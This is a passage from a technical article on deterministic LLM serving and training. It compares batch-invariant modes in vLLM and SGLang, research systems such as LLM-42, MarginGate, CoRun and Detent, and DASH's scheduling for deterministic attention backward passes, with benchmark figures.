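At temperatures above zero, the random numbers used for sampling must not depend on the batch either. SGLang derives them from a hash of each request's own seed. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies repeated exactly when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which one neighboring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens.

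### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines Lab's post gives two figures for the loss in performance, which measure different things. Yang and colleagues cite the loss of about 20%, while LMSYS cites the slowdown of 61.5%.

The 20% figure is for matrix multiplication alone, compared with cuBLAS. The larger figure is for whole runs, in which a server with one GPU used Qwen3-8B to answer 1,000 requests with 90 to 110 tokens each.

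| Setup | Seconds | Relative to default |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default settings | 26 | 1.0 |
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | 55 | 2.1 |
| With an improved attention kernel | 42 | 1.6 |

Slower matrix multiplication can't account for most of the difference. A kernel running at 80% of the speed takes 25% longer, so even if the default run had been all matrix multiplication, its time would have risen only from 26 seconds to about 33. (The loss is larger than 20% for very small batches, but this server had plenty of requests.) Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to its unoptimized integration of the attention kernel into vLLM.

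LMSYS measured SGLang's deterministic mode later the same month, also with Qwen3-8B, on one H200. It sent 256 requests at a time and tried three sets of attention kernels: FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3, and a set written in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels. The table shows how much longer each run took than in normal mode.

| Attention kernels | 1,024 tokens in and out | 4,096 in and out | 8,192 in and out |
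|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Most of the slowdowns are between 25% and 45%, and the average for FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3 is 34.35%. LMSYS presents this as an improvement on Thinking Machines Lab's 61.5%, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the two tests used different serving programs and the SGLang test had much longer answers. LMSYS called the mode significantly slower and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

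SGLang's deterministic mode also works with CUDA graphs, which let a GPU start a whole sequence of kernels with one command. In a test using FlashInfer and 16 requests on an H100, each with 1,024 tokens in and out, CUDA graphs raised the deterministic mode's throughput from 442 to 1,246 tokens per second, or 2.8 times. The speedup is relative to deterministic mode without CUDA graphs, not to ordinary serving.

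Larger models on several GPUs can slow down much more. Xin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s under various loads. Compared with ordinary settings, the time per generated token was 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could process them, so the queue kept growing. A single decoding step in SGLang took 1.4 to 2 times as long, which is a better measure of the slowdown from the kernels themselves. vLLM has since changed how GPUs add up their partial results in this mode, so its current slowdown may be different.

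These kernels slow inference for every user in a batch, even if only one needs them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single deterministic request cut the server's throughput by 56%.

### What vLLM and SGLang support

An operator can turn on either vLLM's or SGLang's mode with one setting. As of late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. As of early December, SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists more attention kernels than at launch.

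| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | A100 generation and newer | FlashAttention 3 by default on the H100 generation and older, FlashInfer or Triton on Blackwell |
| AMD GPUs | Instinct MI200, MI300 and MI350 series | Triton by default |
| Other chips | Intel GPUs | Intel GPUs and Huawei's Ascend |
| Main restrictions | Some faster ways of combining results across GPUs are off | No reuse of cached prompts with FlashInfer or on Intel GPUs |

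Neither mode makes different chips produce the same bits.

vLLM names the models it has tested, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral. Models split across GPUs have to meet a small extra condition: the data that the GPUs add together must come in multiples of 16 bytes. Otherwise vLLM may switch between two methods of addition as the batch changes. All of the tested models meet this condition.

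Some ways of speeding up a model are harder to combine with batch invariance. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a public list of planned work, includes support for NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4. It also includes speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the model checks them together, with a note that this might be hard. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit models compress numbers using a scale based on the largest value in the whole batch, so one user's text can change the scale for everyone. This would happen even in exact arithmetic, so changing the order of addition can't fix it. The model needs a fixed scale or a separate one for each token.

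The modes also fail on some models that use no such compression. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) tested both modes on an H200 by comparing the full list of next-token scores bit for bit. They changed the batch, read prompts in different chunks, and reused cached prompts. They also compared the scores from generating a reply token by token with those from reading the finished reply all at once. If those matched, a checker could verify a reply by reading it, which is much faster than generating it again.

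On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test with both sets of attention kernels they tried, and so did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. SGLang's with Triton passed when the batch or the chunks changed, but only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and reading matched. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations failed some comparisons in every test:

| Matches on Gemma3-4B | Different batch | Different chunks | Generating or reading | Cached prompt |
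|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Gemma 3 is not among the models vLLM lists as tested, and Qin and colleagues describe such mismatches as limits of the modes' coverage, not necessarily bugs. An operator who needs exact replay should still test the specific model and attention kernels, because both modes ran on Gemma with the setting on and still produced different bits.

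### How faster kernels break invariance

Updating a single kernel can make a batch-invariant server's output depend on the batch again. A few dozen operations account for nearly all of a language model's computing, and engineers keep rewriting the kernels that implement them to make them faster (*Racer*, 2026). They usually test a new kernel by running it and a trusted one on random inputs and comparing the outputs. Although nearly all kernels come with such tests, *Racer* found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries.

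These tests can't detect a loss of batch invariance, because they allow for small differences. A kernel that adds numbers in one order for small batches and another for large ones can be accurate in both cases. Some real errors are also too small for the tests to detect. Yang and colleagues found that one split-K method in cuBLAS sometimes leaves out the end of a sum. For matrices of ones with 8,648 terms in each sum, the method returned 8,640. BF16 numbers of that size are 64 apart, so the correct answer would also round to 8,640, and a test with BF16 outputs would miss the error.

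AI agents now write many kernels, which developers typically judge on correctness and speed. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 131 released agent-written kernels. In 83 of them, each request's result should not have depended on the other requests in the batch. The researchers confirmed that 19 of the 83 (23%) gave different bits for the same input when the batch changed.

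One of these kernels splits an attention sum into a number of pieces equal to a target divided by eight times the batch size. If the average text in the batch is long, the target is 528, which is four times the 132 processor units in an H100. This gives 33 pieces with two requests and 17 with four. If the average is shorter, the target is 264. A long prompt in one request can therefore change another request's result even if the number of requests stays the same. This is a sensible way to keep a GPU busy, and an agent rewarded only for speed has no reason to avoid it.

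Bao and colleagues then built BIEvolve, which adds two checks for batch invariance to existing kernel-writing agents. It first scans the source code for signs that the batch affects how the kernel splits its sums. After the usual correctness test, it runs the kernel with different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. If a kernel fails, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. The researchers tested BIEvolve with three agents, all using Gemini 3.7 Flash. Among final kernels that passed the correctness test, the share without a confirmed violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%.

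The kernels kept 91.8% of their original speedup on average. Kernels from two of the agents lost 12 to 14%, while the third agent's kernels were slightly faster than before. The average loss was larger, at 14%, on tasks where the agent's original kernel had broken batch invariance. These losses are modest compared with the slowdowns of the serving modes, but the tests covered individual kernels, not a whole server.

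### Testing and static verification

SGLang's tests send the same prompt in batches of different sizes, mix short and long prompts, and use prompts that share a beginning. They count the distinct replies. In LMSYS's test of 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 distinct replies to one prompt, while deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang later added a test that compares replies with and without cached prompts.

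Scores can change without changing any of the chosen words, so comparing replies can miss a problem. Xin and colleagues therefore compare the bits of the first 16 log-probabilities. Their 26 tests change the other requests, move a request to another position in the batch, and vary how much of its prompt is already in the cache. Position needs to be tested separately from batch size. *CoRun* (2026) notes that a kernel may give the same result at every position in a batch of one size but a different result when the size changes. Conversely, a GEMM method called stream-K splits the sums for different output tiles in different ways, so moving a request within the batch can change its bits.

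Tests can't cover every case. Xin and colleagues count 18,472 configurations of FlashAttention 3 for one common type of model, and estimate that measuring each once would take four GPUs almost five days. A quick test may also skip the batch size at which a kernel switches methods. Bao and colleagues tried their two checks on 200 kernels, half of which had known violations. Running the kernels caught 55% of the violations, scanning the source code caught 83%, and the two together caught 92%. The runs used only a few batches and always put the tested request first. The scan wrongly rejected 2% of the kernels without a known violation, and it can't trace choices made inside a closed library or by an autotuner.

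Yang and colleagues prevent some of these problems in the compiler. When Triton compiles a sum, the order of addition normally depends on how it distributes the numbers among threads, so an autotuner that tries different distributions can also change the rounding. They found that 144 compiled versions of one RMSNorm kernel produced eight different results. They added a mode to Triton that always adds neighboring numbers first, then neighboring sums, and so on. The compiler can then move the work between threads without changing the result.

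This order does not in principle make a sum less parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, as in a tournament, takes only 10 rounds. In practice, 19 of 27 tested combinations of kernel and GPU ran at least 90% as fast as ordinary Triton. Some were much slower, and the worst case on the GB300 ran at 57% of the normal speed.

They also wrote programs that check whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits, without running them. Each program reads a kernel's assembly code, the instructions the compiler produces, and works out the tree of additions behind each output number. Swapping the two inputs of an addition does not change its result, so the program puts them in a standard order and reduces the tree to a short signature. Kernels with the same signature should give the same bits. Tests on 51,152 compiled versions for NVIDIA's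 GB300 and 4,500 for an AMD chip found no exceptions.

An autotuner can use this check to search only among kernel versions that match a chosen reference. A server could then switch between those versions as its batch size changes and still give the same result. However, the check is conservative and often treats equivalent kernels as different. It sorted 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266, so it would rule out many usable kernels. It also doesn't cover the step where NVIDIA's tools translate assembly into machine code, which may reorder additions.

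Even if every kernel is batch invariant, a server can give a kernel the wrong inputs, for instance by reusing a cached prompt that does not quite match. Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a serving program with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching never change the inputs to a request's calculations, and that each Triton kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever the batch, the chunks or the cache layout. The proofs assume that the Triton compiler works correctly.

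Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, including the Gemma model on which the other programs failed. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode on an H200, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default settings of both vLLM and SGLang.

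## Reducing the cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant kernels are slow partly because they use one order of addition for every batch size, even when another order would run faster on the GPU. In 2026 several research groups published designs that get around this by keeping most of a server's fast kernels and controlling how the server uses them.

*LLM-42* compared two kernels on an H100 for one of the large matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B. cuBLAS reached 527 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), while Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194, or 63% less. *LLM-42* attributes the gap to split-K and newer hardware features, which only cuBLAS uses. Thinking Machines Lab reported a loss of about 20%, so the size of the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the test.

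The 56% drop in throughput from a single deterministic request comes from the same study. With ten ordinary requests, an SGLang server generated 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request was deterministic instead, throughput fell to about 415.

Most ordinary kernels have a weaker property, position invariance, which means that a request gets the same output bits in any row of the batch as long as the batch size stays fixed. *CoRun* writes this as Fₙ(PX) = P·Fₙ(X), where F is the kernel, X is a batch of n requests and P is any reordering of the rows. A server can get repeatable results from such a kernel, without replacing it, by always giving it inputs of the same shape.

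### LLM-42: generate fast, then check

LLM-42 lets a user mark individual requests as deterministic. The server generates their tokens at full speed, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if the check disagrees. The idea comes from speculative decoding, but here the same model proposes and checks the tokens. The two passes differ only in rounding, so they nearly always agree. The procedure has five steps:

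1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other prompts.
2. It generates a window of tokens in ordinary batches, but does not show them to the user yet.
3. It feeds the window back through the model in one pass that always has the same shape. If the reply ends early, dummy tokens fill the gap.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the checking pass's token at that point, and throws away the rest.
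5. It replaces the window's cached keys and values with those from the checking pass.

Suppose the window holds four tokens and the server has confirmed a reply up to "Feynman was born". The server continues at full speed, generating "in", "New" and "York". The checking pass then processes "born", "in", "New" and "York" together and computes the next token after each.

| Token read | Fast next token | Checked next token | What the server does |
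|---|---|---|---|
| born | in | in | Keeps "in" |
| in | New | Queens | Replaces "New" with "Queens" |
| New | York | York | Discards it, because it follows a rejected token |
| York | none yet | City | Discards it for the same reason |

The user receives "in Queens". The server keeps the new keys and values for "born" and "in", and the next window starts from "Queens". The fast pass then generates a comma, "New" and "York". The check produces the same three tokens and adds a period, so the server releases four tokens at once. Even if the first fast token were wrong every time, each check would still add one correct token.

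Under lighter load, the fast pass might choose "Queens" straight away. The check would accept it, and the user would get the same sentence. But the checking pass would then process "Queens" in the third slot of the first window instead of the first slot of the second. The method therefore works only if the kernels are position invariant.

The fifth step matters even when every token matches, because the fast pass's keys and values can still differ in their last bits. If they stayed in the cache, they could change which token is chosen later in the reply when the top candidates are nearly tied.

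Checking takes less time per token than generating because the model processes a whole window of tokens at once. On the H100, checking time fell from as much as 0.75 milliseconds per token for small windows to 0.05 for a window of 512 tokens. But a failed check wastes more work when the window is longer. The server had to generate 6.8% extra tokens with a 32-token window and 46.4% extra with a 256-token window. The server therefore checks short windows from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

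With one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary serving. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other.

Other groups found the method less efficient. *CoRun* reports that LLM-42 rejected 18% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork, which may explain the 45% rate. In these tests, LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed determinism.

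The LLM-42 prototype also pauses all requests during a check, even those that don't need checking. It can't reuse cached prompts across requests or conversation turns, because it adds numbers in a different order when processing prompts than when generating replies.

### MarginGate: check only the close calls

LLM-42 checks every token of a deterministic request, although few of them change. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched replies with a deterministic reference on five models and three benchmarks. While the two texts still matched, the next token differed at only 0.3 to 1.3% of steps. MarginGate tries to predict the steps where the token will differ and checks only those.

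The check measures the gap between the two highest raw scores. If rounding can move any score by at most ε, the top token can change only when the gap is no more than 2ε, because the highest score can fall by ε while the second-highest rises by ε. For example, if ε is 0.25, scores of 20 and 19.625 could become 19.75 and 19.875, which reverses their order. Scores of 20 and 19.375 could at worst become 19.75 and 19.625, which keeps the order the same.

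If the gap is below a chosen threshold, MarginGate runs a deterministic check. If the check picks a different token, the server uses that token and replaces the keys and values for the current position, but not for earlier ones. If the tokens agree, the server changes nothing.

This would give a guarantee if the true maximum of ε were known, but Chu and colleagues could only measure ε on sample prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements suggested a threshold of 1.81, yet some replies still changed at a threshold of 2. They therefore tried several thresholds on MATH500, a set of math problems, and chose the lowest at which every reply matched. The table shows the results on an A6000 GPU with eight requests per batch. Overhead is the extra time relative to ordinary BF16 serving.

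| Model | Threshold | Steps checked | MarginGate overhead | LLM-42 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate added much less overhead than LLM-42 on three of the models, about the same on one, and more on the last. Part of its overhead comes from the prototype, which has to restart generation after a mismatch because the serving software offers no way to replace a single cache entry.

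The threshold of 16 is odd because a gap that large means the model rates its first choice almost nine million times as probable as its second. Chu and colleagues explain that this model has a wider range of near ties, but a gap of 16 would not normally count as a near tie. At a threshold of 8, where the ratio is about 3,000, 2.5% of the replies still changed. Rounding at near ties does not seem to explain all of this model's changed replies.

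Matching on every test reply also doesn't rule out occasional failures. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests that each threshold was tested on about 120 replies. If none of 120 replies changes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The overhead grows with load. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 29% with eight requests per batch to 74% with 64. The method covers only greedy decoding, so it does not yet help services that sample tokens.

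### CoRun: always use the same batch shape

CoRun, from researchers at Tencent and two Chinese universities, prevents the batch from changing shape. It processes each prompt alone, then always uses a batch of 256 for generation. If only 20 requests are active, padding fills the other 236 rows, and it also replaces requests as they finish.

Even with padding, results can vary because attention kernels may split their sums according to the lengths of the texts in the batch. CoRun turns this splitting off during generation. It also makes GPUs combine their partial results in a fixed order, and ties each random number generator to a request instead of a batch row.

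*CoRun* proves by induction that two runs with the same prompt and seed produce the same tokens even when the other requests in the batch differ. Each run processes the prompt alone, so both start generating from the same internal state. At every later step the batch has the same shape, so position-invariant kernels give both runs the same scores. The same random number then picks the same token, which leaves both in the same state for the next step.

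The proof assumes that the kernels behave as described, but some don't. Qi and colleagues ran CoRun four times on an H100 with a single request and got two different replies. The cause was the cuDNN attention kernel that had also made ordinary serving vary. Once they disabled it, all runs matched bit for bit.

In tests on Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, CoRun had 15 to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One generation step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds in ordinary vLLM, 32.6 in CoRun and 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode.

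Processing prompts one at a time causes much of the remaining slowdown. In a test that began with 256 requests arriving together, CoRun generated no replies for the first 30 seconds because it was still processing prompts. Turning off splitting in attention slowed serving by another 15 to 41% when prompt lengths varied, but only 1 to 9% when they were similar.

CoRun suits large offline jobs that fill most of the 256 rows. With only one active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded batch had more than 64 rows. Operators must choose the padded batch size before starting the server, which is difficult if traffic varies a lot during the day.

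### Detent: fix what kernel selection reads

Many fast kernels are already batch invariant if their settings don't change. Detent (Xin et al., November 2026) keeps the settings constant by fixing the few values through which the batch affects kernel selection.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, Detent always uses the same row of the mixture-of-experts settings table, instead of the row for the nearest batch size. This single change fixes the values of 14 of the 16 previously batch-dependent choices in that part of the model.

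To find such values, Detent represents kernel selection as a graph that leads from facts about the batch, through intermediate calculations, to the final kernel choices. It then looks for a minimum cut, the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch facts to those choices. Fixing six values was enough for Llama-3.1-70B, and fixing nine was enough for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

An engineer could instead let the server switch among kernels that produce identical bits, but would have to find them by testing because the source code does not show which ones match. In one case, all 18 tuned settings for a mixture-of-experts kernel gave the same bits as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. In another, changing the tile width of an attention kernel changed 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Detent does not need this testing because it never switches kernels.

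Detent uses the same constants for every batch, so they have to be chosen well. Before deployment, a tuner tries different values on sample traffic, which took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. Much of Detent's speed comes from this tuning. With untuned values, some runs in SGLang took more than three times as long.

Xin and colleagues tested Detent with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, in both vLLM and SGLang. With its values tuned for each level of load, Detent took on average 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per generated token as ordinary serving, depending on the type of workload. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang averaged 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. On individual loads, Detent's ratio ranged from 1.01 to 1.22. Detent's accuracy on math problems was about the same as that of SGLang's deterministic mode.

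The speed depends on traffic staying similar. On a server processing long documents, one run with values tuned for chats took 4.17 times as long as with values tuned for that work, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. The operator can tune again, but new values can change the order of addition and therefore the bits. For replay, each set of values needs its own entry in the manifest.

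Detent also requires users to supply kernels that are batch invariant once their settings are fixed. The researchers had to modify an attention kernel and write new kernels to combine results across GPUs. An operator with a different model or chip may have to do similar work.

Kernel developers can also design two fast kernels to give identical results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such attention kernels for generation. As Qin and colleagues explain, one assigns each text to a single processor unit when there are enough texts to keep the GPU busy, and the other spreads each text over several units when there are too few. Both add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible. Batch invariance therefore does not have to be slow, but DeepSeek had to design these kernels specially.

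### Identical tokens and identical internal values

For most users, a server is deterministic if it always returns the same text, but an auditor may also need evidence that the computation was the same. A matching token is weak evidence of this if more than 98% of generation steps give the same token despite different rounding. A provider could secretly serve a slightly compressed copy of a model without changing many short replies. Comparing the bits of internal values, such as the last layer's hidden state, would expose the change much sooner than comparing text.

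Qin and colleagues therefore define inference as deterministic when two runs with the same prompt and sampling state produce bitwise identical scores for every possible next token at every position. The runs then also produce identical tokens.

MarginGate offers identical tokens but not identical keys and values, because when it skips a check, it keeps keys and values that depend on the batch. Chu and colleagues found that in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the keys differed from the reference by a typical L2 distance of 0.56 before any token had changed. An honest operator who hashed such values would fail an exact replay even though the text was correct.

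LLM-42 could suit auditing even though its fast pass varies, because the values it finally keeps come from its checking pass. These values should repeat exactly if the kernels are position invariant. The operator would have to hash them, and an auditor could then, in principle, run the finished reply through the checking pass alone. The published tests, however, mainly compare tokens rather than values. Xin and colleagues found no changes in 87,916 token comparisons.

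CoRun's proof covers internal values as well as tokens. However, its test used only 32 prompts per model, each run alone and then in a batch of 32, with up to eight generated tokens per prompt. All the tokens and their log-probabilities matched. An auditor could replay a single request by filling the other 255 rows with padding, without knowing what else the server was doing at the time.

Detent passed bit-level tests of log-probabilities by Xin and colleagues, who also sampled 512 replies from each of three models. Every reply was bitwise identical when generated in different batches. The log-probabilities also matched those from generation when the model processed the finished replies, so an auditor would not have to generate the replies again.

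LLM-42 adds the window length and the number of requests per check to the manifest of a pinned stack, CoRun adds the padded batch size, and Detent adds the full set of fixed values. None of these designs makes results match across different chips or different numbers of GPUs.

### Comparing the results

The table gives each design's main result in its developers' own tests. "Ordinary" means the serving program with its deterministic mode off.

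| Design | Models | Hardware | Baseline | Metric and result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | Ordinary SGLang | Throughput 2% lower with 1 of 11 requests deterministic | Same tokens for marked requests, given position-invariant kernels |
| MarginGate, Chu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | A6000 | Ordinary BF16 | Running time 29% longer with 8 requests per batch | Same tokens in tests, greedy decoding only |
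| *CoRun* | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | GPU model not named | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Throughput 15–324% higher | Same internal values, given position-invariant kernels |
| Detent, Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four H100s | Ordinary vLLM and SGLang | Time per token 1.04–1.17 times as long | Same internal values, given batch-invariant kernels |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because CoRun reports its gain over a slow deterministic mode, while the others report losses against ordinary serving. For example, a 100% gain over a mode that runs at a quarter of normal speed still leaves a server at half speed. CoRun's 32-request step took 1.7 times as long as ordinary vLLM's, but that figure excludes the wait while CoRun processes prompts one by one, so it isn't comparable with Detent's either.

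LLM-42's 2% loss applies when ten of eleven requests skip the check, whereas Detent makes every request deterministic. Throughput and latency also measure different things, since a server near capacity can keep nearly the same throughput while its users wait much longer.

In the most direct comparison of Detent and LLM-42, Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and ran both systems on one H100 with Llama-3.1-8B. On live chat traffic, Detent's median response time was 3.5 to 5.1% longer than that of ordinary serving. LLM-42's median was 15 to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests were deterministic, and about four to five times as long as Detent's when all of them were. In offline processing of long documents, LLM-42's throughput was up to 2.6% higher than Detent's when no more than a fifth of the requests needed determinism.

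Detent's developers ran this comparison themselves, but they checked their version of LLM-42 against the original, and response times agreed to within 1.1%. A planned check of offline throughput relative to SGLang's deterministic mode failed by 44%, and they replaced it after seeing the data. The planned check failed because that mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the newer version of SGLang, so LLM-42's original lead was measured against a much slower version.

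## Making a training run repeat on the same cluster

Repeating a training run requires run-to-run determinism, often for weeks and across thousands of GPUs. It doesn't require batch invariance, because the developer chooses how many examples go into each step, so the kernels work on matrices of the same shapes both times. Most operations in a training step can be made deterministic with little overhead, but in the backward pass of attention, the usual way of fixing the order of additions leaves much of the GPU idle.

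### Where a training step can vary

The gradient of a weight matrix is a matrix product whose entries are long sums over tokens. A library could use split-K to divide each sum into pieces and combine them in a varying order, but this rarely gains much speed. The gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128, enough to keep an H100's 132 processor units busy without splitting any sum. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore expect turning off split-K to slow large-batch training only slightly.

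In the forward pass, RMSNorm sums squares within one token's row, but the gradient of each learned weight is a sum over tokens. Several processor units split the tokens, and each computes partial sums for its share. A kernel can combine these with atomic additions, or it can write them to memory and let a second kernel add them in a fixed order. The second method adds little overhead because each unit's partial sums fill only one row of a few thousand numbers.

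Mixture-of-experts models must also combine results from their subnetworks. If each token goes to eight subnetworks, eight gradients return to the same row in the backward pass, and a kernel that adds them atomically produces bits that vary between runs. The example scripts for these models in Primus, AMD's training software, turn deterministic mode off because it disables the fast kernels and tuning the scripts rely on.

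In data parallelism, the GPUs also add up their gradients. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, can pass a running sum around a ring or combine partial sums in a tree, and the two methods add in different orders. Developers who want bitwise-repeatable results usually force NCCL to use the ring instead of relying on its automatic selection.

Dropout, which some models use, sets a random selection of values to zero during training. The backward pass has to drop the same values as the forward pass. For attention over 16,384 tokens, a record of the selection would have 268 million entries for each attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids storing this record by saving the state of the random number generator and regenerating the selection in the backward pass. To repeat a whole run, each GPU has to start from the same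 generator state as it did in the original run and draw its random numbers in the same order.

Long runs also stop and restart when hardware fails. The checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run resumes, must hold the weights, the optimizer's values, the random number generator states and the position in the training data. The data loader must then resume with the right examples. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps the batches identical even if the number of GPUs changes. An autotuner that runs again after the restart could still pick different kernels, so developers have to save its choices or turn it off.

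A training run can be stopped and resumed without changing any bits. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on one AMD GPU, saving and resuming every 40 steps. The losses matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit, even in a version of their software that used ordinary rounded sums.

### Why a fixed order leaves processors idle

Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then compares the token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much weight to give their values. The backward pass needs gradients for all three. In FlashAttention-3, each processor unit takes a block of keys and values, works through the queries block by block, and adds up the gradients for its own keys and values internally, in a fixed order. But every block of keys contributes to a query's gradient. With 16,384 tokens and 128 keys per block, up to 128 processor units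 have to add to the same query's gradient.

Atomic additions make this fast because each unit adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, but the order of additions then changes from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated identical backward passes ten times and measured the largest deviation in the gradients. It averaged 0.00024 with a full mask, where every token attends to every other, and 0.00049 with a causal mask, which most language models use so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

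FlashAttention-3 also has a deterministic mode, in which the units add their results one at a time in a fixed order. On NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, this mode lowered backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9% compared with atomic additions.

For example, suppose four processors, A to D, hold the first to fourth blocks of keys and must add their contributions to each query block's gradient in that order. Computing a contribution takes 4 microseconds, and adding it takes 1. Under a causal mask, the first block of keys affects all four blocks of queries, while the last affects only the fourth. D therefore has one contribution to make, and it is ready after 4 microseconds. But A works through the queries from first to last, so it doesn't finish adding to the fourth block until 20 microseconds. B and C then take 1 microsecond each, so D has to wait 18 microseconds before it can add its contribution.

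### DASH: change the schedule

Qiang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance argue that most of this waiting is avoidable. DASH represents the backward pass as a graph of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks must wait for others. It then looks for a schedule that shortens the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must run one after another.

The simplest change is to work through the queries in reverse. All four processors then begin with the fourth block, and each waits only for the additions just before its own:

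| Processor | Query blocks it contributes to | Wait before first addition, usual order | Wait, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 µs | 0 µs |
| B | 2, 3 and 4 | 6 µs | 1 µs |
| C | 3 and 4 | 12 µs | 2 µs |
| D | 4 | 18 µs | 3 µs |

D now finishes after 8 microseconds instead of 23 and can start on the next attention head, where it takes the longest block. With n processors, m heads, computing time c and adding time r, the model gives these total times:

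- Usual order: m·n·(c + r) + (n − 1)·r
- Reversed order, for an even number of heads: m·(n + 1)·(c + r)/2 + (n − 1)·r

In the example, two heads take 43 microseconds in the usual order and 28 in the reversed order. With many processors and heads, the usual order takes almost twice as long.

DASH also offers shift scheduling, which removes the remaining waits in the model by starting each processor on a different block. With a full mask, A takes the query blocks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, B takes them in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on, so no two processors need to add to the same block at the same time. For causal masks, a variant evens out the work by pairing long blocks of keys with short ones. In the example, two heads would take 25 microseconds, with no processor idle.

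The speedup on real GPUs is smaller than the model predicts. Qiang and colleagues tested DASH on H800s with random BF16 inputs, a hidden dimension of 2,048, and attention heads of size 64 or 128. Each test used 16,384 tokens, split into sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens. DASH's deterministic backward pass ran up to 1.28 times as fast as the one in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode.

The best schedule depended on the shape. With a full mask and a single text of 16,384 tokens, shift scheduling was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3. The processors must signal to one another when they finish adding, which takes from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles, and the model does not include this delay. With a causal mask and heads of size 128, the more complex schedule needed about ten extra registers (the fastest storage on the chip) per thread. That pushed some data into slower memory,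 so simply reversing the order worked better.

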